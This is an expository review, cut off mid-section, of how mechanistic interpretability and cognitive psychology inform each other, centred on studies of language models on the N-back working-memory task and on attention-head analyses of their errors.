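# Mechanistic interpretability and cognitive psychology: where each has helped the other and where it has misled

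## What the two fields study and how their findings can be compared

Cognitive psychology is the study of mental processes such as memory, attention and language comprehension. Psychologists cannot observe these processes directly, so they set controlled tasks and infer the processes from measures such as how quickly people answer, which mistakes they make and what they recall first. Mechanistic interpretability is a much younger field within AI research. Researchers try to work out what a neural network computes by measuring and altering the numbers inside it, somewhat as an engineer might reconstruct a program from its compiled code.

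Since about 2023, researchers have given large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the tasks that psychologists give people, and then looked inside the models for what produced the results. Some have offered their findings as hypotheses about human memory or language. The approach is attractive because the two fields have complementary strengths. Psychologists have more than a century of carefully designed tasks, but they cannot switch off one component of a healthy person's memory and repeat the identical trial. Interpretability researchers can do this with a model as many times as they like, though often without much theory of what to look for.

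### From behaviour to a hidden process

Psychologists call a standard task with known human results a paradigm. In free recall, for example, people study a list of words and then report as many as they can, in any order. To test theories, an experimenter changes one thing (the length of the list, the delay, or a distracting second task), holds the rest constant, and checks which theory predicted the effect on recall. Some conditions matter far more than others for telling theories apart. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a model can fit human data well on average and still fail to reproduce the difference between conditions that the experiment was designed to test.

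Researchers can often learn more about how a system works from its errors than from its successes. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Simple counting would not be expected to produce such a large difference. The likely cause is that 30 appears more often than 29 in ordinary text. A pattern of successes and errors that points to a particular process, as this one does, is called a behavioural signature.

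Another kind of evidence is the dissociation, in which a manipulation or injury damages one ability and spares another. Some patients with brain damage can repeat a string of digits normally but forget a conversation within minutes, while others show the reverse. It is hard to explain both groups with a single memory store, and this is one reason psychologists distinguish working memory, which holds a few items briefly, from longer-lasting kinds.

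Behaviour often fits two explanations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) discusses false-belief tasks, stories in which a character believes something that the reader knows to be untrue. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3 did about as well on them as nine-year-old children. The model may have tracked what the characters believed, or it may have absorbed many similar stories from its training text. Tomer Ullman then changed small details of the stories while keeping the need to reason about a false belief, and the model's performance dropped markedly. This is evidence against the first explanation for that model.

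Millière and Buckner raise a further worry that better scores would not remove. A psychological test validated on people relies on assumptions about how people solve it. For children, independent evidence supports those assumptions, such as the early age at which the ability appears. For a language model, that support has to be established separately. Attributing a human mental process to a model on this kind of evidence is anthropomorphic interpretation, as later sections use the term, and borrowed psychological names make it easier. Failures call for the same caution, because a model may have the underlying ability but fail because of how a question is phrased.

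There is also a more mundane obstacle. A language model's basic output is a set of probabilities, while a psychologist may have recorded reading times in milliseconds. Someone has to decide which stands for which, and Shah and colleagues call that decision a linking hypothesis. A common one uses surprisal, defined as

surprisal(token) = −log p(token | preceding tokens),

and assumes that people take longer over words with higher surprisal. Other researchers simply put the human instructions in the prompt and score the answers. Shah and colleagues warn that a strong fit under one linking hypothesis may weaken or vanish under another, and that larger models do not necessarily predict human reading times better.

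### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token's vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer uses the vector's current value to compute an update, which it adds to the vector. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, its billions of internal parameters, to improve these predictions over a large body of text.

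Most of a layer's machinery works on one position at a time. The exceptions are the attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. Write x(s) for the residual stream at position s. To the stream at position t, a head adds

Σ a(t,s) · W x(s), summed over all positions s up to t.

The weights a(t,s) are positive and sum to one, and the head computes new weights for each text by scoring how well position s matches position t. The matrix W, which determines what the head copies, stays fixed after training. Saying that a head "attends" to a token means only that the token's weight is large. A circuit is a group of heads and other components that together produce a given behaviour.

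Within a single prompt, a model can pick up a format, a name or a pattern with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and the best-known proposal about its mechanism is the induction head. Suppose the text runs "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". At the second "cat", an induction head attends to "sat", the token that followed "cat" the first time, and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. To meet the formal definition, a head must do both on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowledge of English cannot help. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so it is not a stored table of phrases. (An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, as the section on free recall explains.) *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic, drew on 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of individual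 heads to argue that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. The evidence was causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones.

### Decoding information and intervening on it

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, the values its components take while it processes a text. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give parts of speech as an example. A researcher records the activations for each word in "The cat meows for dinner" and many other sentences, then trains the probe to label the words as determiners, nouns, verbs and so on. If the probe also succeeds on sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain information about parts of speech.

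The model may not use the information that a probe decodes. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments one might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, collect evidence that models encode linguistic properties their training task does not require, and that a probe's accuracy does not reliably track how much the information matters to the model's behaviour. The same problem arises with brains. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. A very flexible probe may also learn the classification on its own, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the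 model.

To find out what a model uses, researchers intervene. Three methods recur in the cases that follow.

- Ablation removes or neutralises a component, and the researcher checks which behaviour suffers.
- Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run into another. One might take an activation from a run on "The keys to the cabinet", insert it into a run on "The key to the cabinet", and see whether the model's preference moves from "is" towards "are".
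- A steering vector is a direction that the researcher adds to the model's activations in order to push its behaviour one way or another.

Interventions give much better evidence than a probe, but their results can also mislead. Hu and colleagues describe self-repair, in which later components partly make up for an ablation, by an amount that varies from input to input. A small effect therefore does not show that the ablated component played no part. A large effect can be misleading too. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but permanent lesions there cause only a temporary deficit, because the sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream. The results of activation patching can also depend on how the researcher corrupts the input and which score she reports.

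Even a clean effect shows only that a component matters, not what it does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the supposed operation in advance and using it to predict where the effect should appear, which quantities should change, and which should stay the same. Psychologists use the same reasoning to design dissociations.

### Levels of analysis

Most writers on the subject use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr to explain in what sense a model and a group of people who behave alike are doing the same thing. Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

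*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the three levels with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might work in decimal digits, carrying when a column exceeds nine, or it might work in binary. At the implementation level, it might be built from cogs or silicon. A decimal machine and a binary machine both add 89 and 12 to get 101, so correct answers alone can't show which algorithm a register uses. Mistakes might, because a fault in carrying would spoil different sums in the two machines, which is why psychologists care so much about errors.

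He and colleagues apply the same distinction to grammar. "This model completes sentences grammatically" is a claim at the computational level. An algorithmic claim would be that the model finds the subject, determines whether it is singular or plural, and then picks a matching verb. Naming the units that encode the subject's number is a claim about implementation. Two systems can match at the computational level and differ at the other two. For example, a transformer can repeat back a list by copying tokens still in its prompt, while a person has to recall the words from memory.

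Researchers disagree about where mechanistic interpretability belongs in this scheme. Ku and colleagues assign behavioural methods such as error analysis to the algorithmic level, and put induction heads and activation patching under implementation. Davies and Khakzar think that interpretability now reaches the algorithmic level, since it can identify the operations a trained network has learned. The second view is more useful for comparisons with people. No one expects to find attention heads in the brain, so a model's mechanism can match a human one only in its steps, such as finding the earlier occurrence of an item and retrieving what came after it. There is some support for focusing on the steps, since Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes while the components carrying it out changed.

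*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes behavioural, representational and mechanistic levels, which correspond roughly to testing a model from outside, probing it and intervening on it. These are levels of evidence, similar but not identical to Marr's three levels, and the mechanistic level provides the strongest evidence for claims about a model's cognition.

### Two directions of exchange and four questions

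Each field can use the other's findings. Interpretability researchers can use a paradigm from psychology to decide what to look for in a model. The paradigm provides conditions that distinguish between rival explanations, and theories specific enough to suggest what a component should be doing. Psychologists can also treat a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about people. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls integration with cognitive science a priority and says both fields should benefit.

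The second direction needs more care because a model may predict human text well using computations quite unlike those that produced the text. As Hu and colleagues put it, correspondence "cannot be assumed". The model provides a precise hypothesis, which then needs testing by other means, such as behavioural experiments on people.

Each case in the following sections faces the same four questions:

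1. Does the behaviour match? The comparison should cover the errors and the critical conditions as well as the average score.
2. Does the mechanism match? The relevant similarity is in the algorithm.
3. Did anyone test the mechanism by intervention? A correlation or a successful probe does not count.
4. Did the mechanism yield a prediction that someone checked in people?

The answers are fairly independent. Researchers can establish a circuit beyond reasonable doubt by intervening on the model and still learn nothing about people, because the third question concerns only the model. But a loose analogy sometimes suggests an experiment worth running.

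### How the exchange became organised

The framework papers by Davies and Khakzar and by He and colleagues both date from August 2024. Davies and Khakzar compared most deep learning research to behaviourism, the dominant school of academic psychology in the 1950s, which tried to explain conduct through stimulus and response alone. Behaviourism failed to account for language acquisition and working memory, among other things, and in the 1960s it gave way to a psychology of mental representations. They argued that most deep learning research still rested on the behaviourist assumption and that interpretability offered a way out. They divided interpretability into semantic interpretation, the study of what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs on those representations. He and colleagues sorted the methods of neuroscience and cognitive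 science by Marr's levels and observed that interpretability researchers had concentrated on implementation and largely neglected the computational level.

CogInterp (2025), the first Workshop on Interpreting Cognition in Deep Learning Models, took place in San Diego on 7 December 2025 as part of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The organisers defined "cognitive interpretability" as the study of the processes that lie between behavioural tests and mechanistic interpretability, and asked how a model performs a task as well as whether it can. The invited speakers included the psychologist Jay McClelland, and the *Accepted Papers* included "Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads" and "Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa". The workshop was mostly meant to use cognitive science to understand AI models, rather than the reverse. Its *Call for Papers* listed behavioural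 experiments on AI models as potentially out of scope if they aimed to further the understanding of the human mind.

A second CogInterp is not among the 102 workshops that NeurIPS (2026) announced for 11–13 December 2026, though the list includes "Interpretability as a Science" and "DevAI: Developmental Perspectives on AI". Nor is it among the 44 that *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) lists for ICML, another large conference in the field. The exchange between the two fields continued under other names: ICLR's *From Human Cognition to AI Reasoning* aimed to bring cognitive scientists and AI researchers together, and BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) invited interpretability research inspired by psychology, linguistics and neuroscience. Papers by Shah and colleagues, from August 2026, and by Hu and colleagues, from November, also continue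 this exchange. Sashank Varma of Georgia Tech is an author of both. Both concern when a finding about a model can support a claim about something beyond it, a question that CogInterp had kept at the edge of its scope.

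## Claims that language models have a limited working-memory capacity

People can hold only a few things in mind at once, which is one of the best-known findings about human memory. Researchers gave ChatGPT a standard test of working memory and reported a limit of about the same size. Their claim started a dispute over what the test measures in a language model and whether such a model has a working memory at all.

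### The N-back task

In the N-back task, a person sees a stream of letters, one at a time, and decides whether each letter matches the one N positions earlier. Here is a short stream with the correct answers under 2-back instructions:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | F | K | T | K | R | T |
| Letter two back | none | none | F | K | T | K |
| Correct answer | no match | no match | no match | match | no match | no match |

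The only match is at position 4, where K repeats the K at position 2. The T at position 6 is harder. It is not a match, because the earlier T came three positions back. Psychologists call a letter that repeats at a nearby but wrong distance a lure. Someone who answers "match" may have remembered the T but confused its position, or may have misunderstood the instructions and followed a 3-back rule, under which the T would be a match.

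The n-back task requires people to keep the last N letters in order, add each new one and drop the oldest. They do worse as N grows, with a clear drop at about 3-back, and they give false alarms most often on lures, which are letters that match a recent letter but not the one N back. Psychologists usually explain lure errors as a failure to select the right item from among its competitors.

Plain accuracy is a poor score here, because most letters are not matches. If 8 letters in 24 are matches, someone who always answers "no match" gets 67% right without remembering anything. Psychologists therefore prefer a measure of sensitivity called d' ("d prime"), which expresses how far apart a person's responses to matches and non-matches lie, in units of their spread. They calculate it as

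d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where the hit rate is the share of matches the person catches, the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches the person wrongly calls matches, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d' of 0, and so does always giving the same answer. A person with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a d' of 1, and one with 84% and 16% has a d' of 2.

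The usual figure for the capacity of working memory comes from the psychologist Nelson Cowan, who argued in 2001 that people can hold about four chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person treats as one unit, which helps to explain why most people can repeat back about seven digits. The N at which someone begins to fail an N-back task doesn't measure this capacity alone, because the task also demands constant updating and resistance to lures. In 2007 Michael Kane and colleagues found that N-back scores correlated only weakly with operation span, an established test in which people memorise items while checking sums. If both tests mainly measured capacity, the correlation should have been strong. De Langis, Park and colleagues also cautioned in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026) that N-back is often not the most representative measure of capacity.

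### The ChatGPT study

Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the n-back task to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They generated 50 sequences each for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back. Each sequence had 24 letters, including 8 matches, and they sent the model one letter per turn. In other conditions they surrounded each letter with meaningless symbols, told the model whether its previous answer was correct, or asked it to explain its reasoning. They also built a spatial version from text grids in which an X moved from cell to cell. As a rule of thumb, they took a model's capacity to be the N at which its sensitivity (d') fell to about 1.

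With plain letters, GPT-3.5 did well at 1-back and steadily worse up to 3-back, where its d' was only just above 1. Gong and colleagues put its capacity at about three, as for people, and judged the results with feedback and with reasoning to be similar. That figure looks less stable in their significance tests. With feedback, d' was no longer reliably above 1 by 2-back, and with the added symbols it was not reliably above 1 at any N. On a three-by-three grid, d' was reliably above 1 only at 1-back, but on a seven-by-seven grid it was at 2-back as well.

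Gong and colleagues also tested seven other models on the plain letters. GPT-4 stayed far above the threshold at all three levels, but because of the cost, the researchers did not look for its limit. Six small open models did not reliably exceed a d' of 1 even at 1-back, which requires remembering only one letter.

The paper concluded that ChatGPT has a capacity limit "strikingly similar to that of humans". It suggested that the limit might be a fundamental constraint arising from the model's architecture, and that the mechanisms might resemble human ones in some respects. But the threshold was a judgement based on the task's overall difficulty, and a different threshold would have given a different capacity.

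A person doing 3-back can no longer see the earlier letters, but a language model's input still contains the whole sequence, and its attention heads can draw on any position at every step. GPT-3.5 therefore had no need to hold three letters in a small store, so it was unclear what limited capacity it could be running out of.

### Failing the task or misunderstanding it

Before psychologists interpret a low score, they check that the participant understood the instructions. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) applied that check to GPT-3.5 and seven open models, using the letter sequences from the ChatGPT study. They changed the answer format so that the model had to name the letter it was comparing, as in "a and k are different", which let them see which letter it had retrieved when it answered wrongly. Before each test, they showed the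 model a full 24-letter example with correct answers.

All eight models retrieved the right letter every time at 1-back. At 2-back and 3-back they fell into three tiers:

| Tier | Models | Correct letter, 2-back | Correct letter, 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Qwen 1.5 14B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | 9–15% | 8–22% |
| Middle | Gemma 2 27B | 57% | 36% |
| Middle | GPT-3.5 | 51% | 43% |
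| High | Qwen 2 72B | 81% | 84% |
| High | Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 93% |

To test whether the weaker models understood the task, Hu and Lewis gave 2-back instructions to one model from each tier, then measured the probability it assigned to three ready-made sets of answers, which were correct for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back respectively. A model that understands the instructions should assign the highest probability to the 2-back answers, even if it would make mistakes when generating its own. Llama 3.1 70B did so with the instructions alone, while Gemma 2 27B did so only after seeing the worked example. Qwen 1.5 14B assigned the highest probability to the 1-back answers even with the example, so it was apparently doing another task.

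A further test placed almost no demand on memory. The researchers gave Qwen 1.5 14B sequences of just four letters and corrected it after each one. In ten attempts it never got two in a row right. A memory limit is unlikely to explain that failure.

Gemma 2 27B failed in another way. It began the 2-back task correctly, then drifted toward 1-back answers, which outnumbered 2-back answers from about halfway through the sequence. Hu and Lewis suspected that the model's earlier mistakes, which stayed in the prompt, were acting as misleading examples. To test this, they replaced its earlier answers with 1-back answers. The more they replaced, the more often the model went on to follow the 1-back rule. They attribute GPT-3.5's poor average to the same drift, although the curves they plot are for Gemma.

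Hu and Lewis then tested Llama 3.1 70B on levels up to 10-back. Its performance declined steadily, but for every N below 10 it assigned a higher probability to answers following the correct rule than to answers following any other, and the probability fell as the rule moved further from the correct N in either direction. They take this as a sign that the model understood the task. Putting worked examples of every level from 1-back upwards before the test raised the share of correctly retrieved letters from 75% to 80% at 8-back, from 66% to 80% at 9-back and from 57% to 72% at 10-back. With these examples, match-or-no-match accuracy at the same three levels was 90%, 90% and 85%.

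These percentages somewhat overstate the model's performance because they seem to count all 24 letters, including the first ten at 10-back, for which the correct retrieval is "none". If Llama got all of those right, it retrieved the correct letter for about a quarter of the other fourteen before practice and about half after it. That is still far better than chance, and the gain from practice looks larger than it does in the original percentages.

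Llama scored 62% on the 3-back task after short interactive examples with feedback, which resemble the practice people get, compared with 93% after a single long example. Asking models to recite the last N letters before answering greatly improved their scores, even in the low tier, though people would not have time to do this between letters.

### What remains of the capacity limit

Hu and Lewis's results remove the basis for claiming that language models can hold only three items in working memory. GPT-3.5's score may reflect a gradual loss of the instructions, and a model with the same general architecture can do 3-back almost perfectly. Other tests also make a three-item store implausible. de Langis and colleagues gave six open models several working-memory tasks, using thirty versions of the prompts to reduce the effect of wording. At 3-back the models' accuracy ranged from 67% to 85%,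 close to the typical human figure of 75%. Yet the same models repeated lists of fifty digits with at least 99% accuracy, and on operation span they scored 92% or more, against about 53% for people.

The comparison also shows how much accuracy depends on the set-up. Llama 3.1 8B was right 76% of the time at 1-back in this study, but it was right every time with Hu and Lewis's worked example and answer format.

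The finding that performance declines as N increases has held up better than the claimed capacity of three. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026), by the lead author of the ChatGPT study, tested 15 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained three solved sequences and gave the correct answers to earlier letters, so a model could not be misled by its own mistakes. Median d' still fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. To check whether the models had misunderstood the task, Gong looked for the rule that best fitted each model's answers. That rule used the wrong N in only 14 of 90 cases, all of them small models at 4-back or above.

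The models' errors also resembled people's. At 2-back, the models answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures one position away from the target, but to 4% of other non-matches. This pattern is better evidence of a resemblance than a similar average score, though it does not establish that the mistakes have the same cause as in people. Since the letters stay in the input, the difficulty must lie in retrieving or using them. The next section describes attempts to find out which.

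Researchers have also tried to link these scores to reasoning, since people who do well on working-memory tests tend to reason well too. In *Working Memory Identifies Reasoning Limits in Language Models*, Zhang, Jian and colleagues (2024) examined the limits of models' abilities as the models grow. In the summary accompanying their code, they describe the working memory of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as comparable to people's and attribute the models' remaining weaknesses in reasoning to poor planning. Hu and Lewis object that the study's version of N-back presented all the letters at once, which changes the demands of the task, and that the researchers did not control for models misunderstanding the task.

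Evidence is mixed on whether a large span comes with other cognitive abilities. De Langis and colleagues found that their models had large spans but were not as strong at mental control. On a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning, healthy adults were right 77% of the time and the best model 53%. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that backward digit span, the ability to repeat digits in reverse, correlated with scores on two sets of abstract pattern puzzles across 15 models. That correlation could simply mean that better models are better at most things.

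### Whether models have a working memory at all

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, reject the whole line of research on N-back. The task tests working memory in people because the letters disappear, but in a language model it tests the use of the context window, the text available to the model as input. They argue that a fair test must involve information that appears nowhere in that text, and they devised three games that do this.

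In the simplest, the experimenter asks the model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, and then asks whether it is, say, 4. Separate conversations cover the other numbers. If the model settles on a number before the question and answers honestly, exactly one number earns a "yes", so the probabilities must add up:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1.

Huang and colleagues estimated each probability from 200 conversations. For 11 of 17 models the total was below 0.05, because the models almost always answered no. One version of GPT-4o reached 1.09, but this was probably an accident, since its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20. The models answered yes most often when the number was 7.

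The second game resembles Twenty Questions. The model is asked to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others in size, weight and so on. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model not having chosen an object. But when they told GPT-4o which object to use and gave it the correct rankings as a control, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games, so most of the failures seem to have another cause.

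For the third game, Huang and colleagues adapted a magic trick. They asked the model to think of four numbers and follow instructions to duplicate, shuffle and discard them. The last remaining number should then equal one set aside earlier. Models that answered directly succeeded in at most 26% of trials. Some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did far better, with o3-mini succeeding in 97% of trials and DeepSeek-R1 in all 150. Huang and colleagues regard writing out the steps as a way around the problem, since it puts the numbers in the text. They report no human results, and many people might also want pen and paper to track eight numbers through the trick.

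Others have found the same weakness in word and number games. In an example from *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 hosts a game and writes that it has thought of a five-letter word. When pressed, it replies that there is no word. This reply is weak evidence by itself, because a model's description of its own workings may be wrong, but it agrees with the number-guessing results. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) makes a similar case about Bulls-and-Cows, a game in which the host must keep a secret number.

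Huang and colleagues are right that N-back does not show that a model can keep something in mind unprompted. But the task may still be relevant to working memory, which psychologists define as the ability to use information as well as hold it. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* argues that some human limits may arise because items interfere with one another while a person is manipulating them, which could happen even if storage were perfect. On that view, a permanently visible list helps researchers because it removes forgetting and leaves interference. The 15 models in that study repeated digits almost perfectly in the original order but did very badly in reverse.

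There is also reason to doubt Huang and colleagues' suggestion that the missing hidden state is a fixed property of transformers. The activations computed for earlier tokens remain available to later attention heads, so a model could in principle encode a secret number there without writing it down. The games are evidence that the tested models do not do this reliably, but training may change how models use such unwritten information. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes models trained to carry out intermediate steps in the activations of fixed blocks of filler text, with better results than established alternatives. This gives the models a hidden workspace for solving one problem, but it does not show that they can keep a secret throughout a conversation.

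### Results on newer models

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models with 50 people on digit span and N-back. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, appear to be the most recent models with published results on both tests, though their developers have since released newer models. Both repeated 20 digits, the longest list tested, while people averaged 6.9. On N-back, GPT-5.4 scored 93%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98%, and people scored 87%.

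The N-back figures need caution. People did 1-back, 2-back and 3-back, but the published prompt for the models describes only 1-back. Two other models scored 32% and 0%. A score of zero on a two-choice task points to a problem with the instructions or answer format, a concern much like the one Hu and Lewis raised. The results for reversed digits also conflict with the collapse reported elsewhere, since GPT-5.4 and several smaller models could reverse all 20. Differences in the models, prompts or list lengths might explain this, but nobody seems to have tested which.

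Wang and colleagues also tried to give models a human working-memory limit. They let a model store notes in only four slots, following Cowan's estimate, and then made it answer from the notes alone. With this restriction, two versions of the small model Qwen3-8B had digit spans of 7 and 8, close to the human average. GPT-5.4 still recalled 19 digits and Claude Opus 4.6 all 20, presumably by packing several digits into each slot.

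The models' errors still differed from people's even when their scores came closer to human scores. After getting one digit wrong, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time. Models with four slots did so 94% of the time, because they often left off the end of the list. Models told only to imitate a person with limited memory did so 56% of the time, and they frequently reproduced the whole list with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which people rarely do.

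## Why models fail the N-back task, seen from inside

The previous section's example of a lure was the final T in F, K, T, K, R, T, where the letter two back is a K. Researchers have proposed two explanations for why a language model might wrongly answer "match" there, and both predict the same pattern of mistakes.

### Two explanations of the same error

On the precision account, the model's attention heads fail to focus on the right position. A head should attend to the K, but the earlier T is only one place further away. If the model can't clearly separate neighbouring positions, some of the attention goes to that T. The model then compares T with T and reports a match.

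According to the interference account, attention does reach the K. But the model's internal state also contains traces of the other recent letters, including the earlier T, and these traces make the model more likely to answer "match".

The precision account rests on the softmax, the formula that turns a head's scores into attention weights:

a(t,s) = exp(score(t,s)) / Σ exp(score(t,u)), summed over all positions u up to t.

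Since the weights sum to one, every other position takes a share away from the target. If M other positions each score at least Δ below the target, the target receives at least 1/(1 + M·e^(−Δ)) of the attention. With 20 other positions, this minimum is about 50% when Δ is 3 and 88% when Δ is 5. So a head can be precise if it learns a large enough gap in scores, and the dispute is partly about whether it does.

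The account comes from Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*. They trained very small transformers on the N-back task alone. Each had one layer with one attention head, and none of the further processing that normally follows attention. During training, attention gathered on the position N back, and accuracy on a letter rose with the attention its target received. As N increased, accuracy fell and attention became more spread out. They measured the spread by the total entropy of the weights,

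H = −Σ a(t,s) log a(t,s), summed over all pairs of positions,

which is zero when each letter attends to a single position.

This evidence is correlational, since Gong and Zhang did not test the effect of altering the attention. Most of their slightly larger models, with either two layers or more attention heads, also scored above 95% at every N from 1 to 3, though with small declines. They cautioned against comparing such simple models directly with pretrained ones.

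They took the idea from the executive-attention theory of human working memory, associated with the psychologist Randall Engle. Shipstead, Lindsey and colleagues (2014), from Engle's laboratory, describe working memory as the system that lets people attend to memories relevant to their goals. On this theory, capacity depends more on how well a person controls attention than on the size of a store. "Attention" in a transformer is just a weighted average, so the shared word makes the parallel look closer than it is. The theory also doesn't favour the precision account. It holds that people need attention to retain information despite interference, and Gong's later study lists Engle's work among the interference accounts.

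In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (titled "In-context superposition" in the conference version), Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) argued that interference explains these failures. They showed that a two-layer transformer can learn to solve working-memory tasks perfectly, while various much larger pretrained models still make errors, so the basic architecture can't be what limits the pretrained models. The errors increased with memory load and were biased towards recent items. Inside the models, the representations of several items overlapped, so recalling one depended on suppressing the rest. Performance improved when the researchers suppressed information about which letters had appeared.

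That result is causal evidence that letter content interferes, but it doesn't rule out the precision account. As Gong points out, attention that shifts to a neighbouring position would also produce errors biased towards neighbours. Averaged over many trials, the models' attention peaked at the target, with some weight on either side. An average can't show where attention went on the trials the models got wrong.

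### Where attention goes on the errors

Gong therefore looked at individual trials in the 15 open models whose scores appear in the previous section. The models come from three families (Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5), and the smallest has 70 million parameters.

Gong first searched for the attention heads that perform the task, using activation patching on one head at a time. The paired sequences differed only in the target letter, which changed the correct answer between "match" and "no match". One head usually dominated, and at 2-back it accounted for between 16% and 73% of the difference between the runs, depending on the model. Ablating the ten most important heads lowered d' by a median of 0.93, while ablating ten random heads from the same layers had no effect.

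Gong then measured how much attention the five most important heads sent from the current letter to the target and to the letters on either side of it. The heads counted as having located the target if it received at least as much attention as either neighbour. The summary figures exclude GPT-2 Large because its top heads attended to none of these three letters. In the other models, the heads located the target on about 90% of correctly answered matches, but on only about 25% of correctly answered non-matches.

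These heads seem to attend to an earlier copy of the current letter, which is at the target position on a match trial. A head that always attended N positions back would locate the target equally often on match and non-match trials.

The most informative errors are misses, where the model answers "no match" to a true match. Imprecise attention doesn't explain most of them, since attention was off target on a median of only 16% of misses at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back. To find where the answer went wrong, Gong trained a classifier to read it from the heads' outputs. On 41–57% of misses, the classifier read the wrong answer even though attention was on the target. On another 27–43%, it read the right answer, which the later layers then lost.

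Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, is an important exception to the medians. Its attention was off target on 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. Gong notes that larger models spread the task over more heads, so the top five may not represent where such a model attends overall. That is a fair reply, but it also means we can't use these heads to show that the largest model finds the target. The evidence from misses is strongest for the smaller models.

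On lure false alarms, by contrast, a neighbouring letter, usually the lure itself, received more attention than the target in 91–96% of cases. Taken alone, this seems to support the precision account.

Gong still places the fault after attention, because attending to the lure isn't a mistake in itself. A head that searches for the current letter will attend to the lure, which is the same letter, and the same search finds the target on a match trial. The model also needs the distance, to tell whether the letter appeared N positions back or one position nearer or further. If the model computes the distance but makes little use of it, the failure lies in what Gong calls readout, the step from the model's internal information to its answer.

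To test whether the model represents the distance, Gong trained a linear probe to tell matches from lures using the residual stream at the current letter. Gong evaluated the probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen match higher than a randomly chosen lure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Gong scored the model's own answers by how strongly it preferred "match" over "no match".

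| Median across models | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the model's own preference | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| AUC of the probe | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Lure false alarms that the probe classified as lures | 95% | 86% |

The models' answers barely distinguished matches from lures, but a simple classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly from the models' activations. The classifier did no better than chance on the vectors entering the first layer, so the models' layers compute this information. It is clearest in the middle layers and fades towards the output.

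The result is weaker for the four GPT-2 models. At 3-back, the probe classified only 53–69% of their false alarms as lures, so some of the information may be missing when these models make a mistake.

The model doesn't use the distance, even though a probe can decode it. This kind of gap is usually an objection to probes, but here it is the finding. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan, 2026) reports a similar gap between available and used information in how language models keep track of several entities. A probe can't show what prevents the model from using the distance, so Gong used interventions to test whether the other letters were responsible.

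### Sharpening attention and removing distractors

If attention is too diffuse, sharpening it should help. Gong sharpened the top three heads by dividing their attention scores by a number below 1 before the softmax, which widens the gaps between scores. With a divisor of 0.67, for example, a lead of 2 becomes about 3, so the leading position gets about 20 times its competitor's weight instead of about 7 times. Sharpening raised d' by a median of just 0.05. Flattening the same heads with a divisor of 2 lowered it by 0.32, so sharpness matters, but the heads were already close to the best setting.

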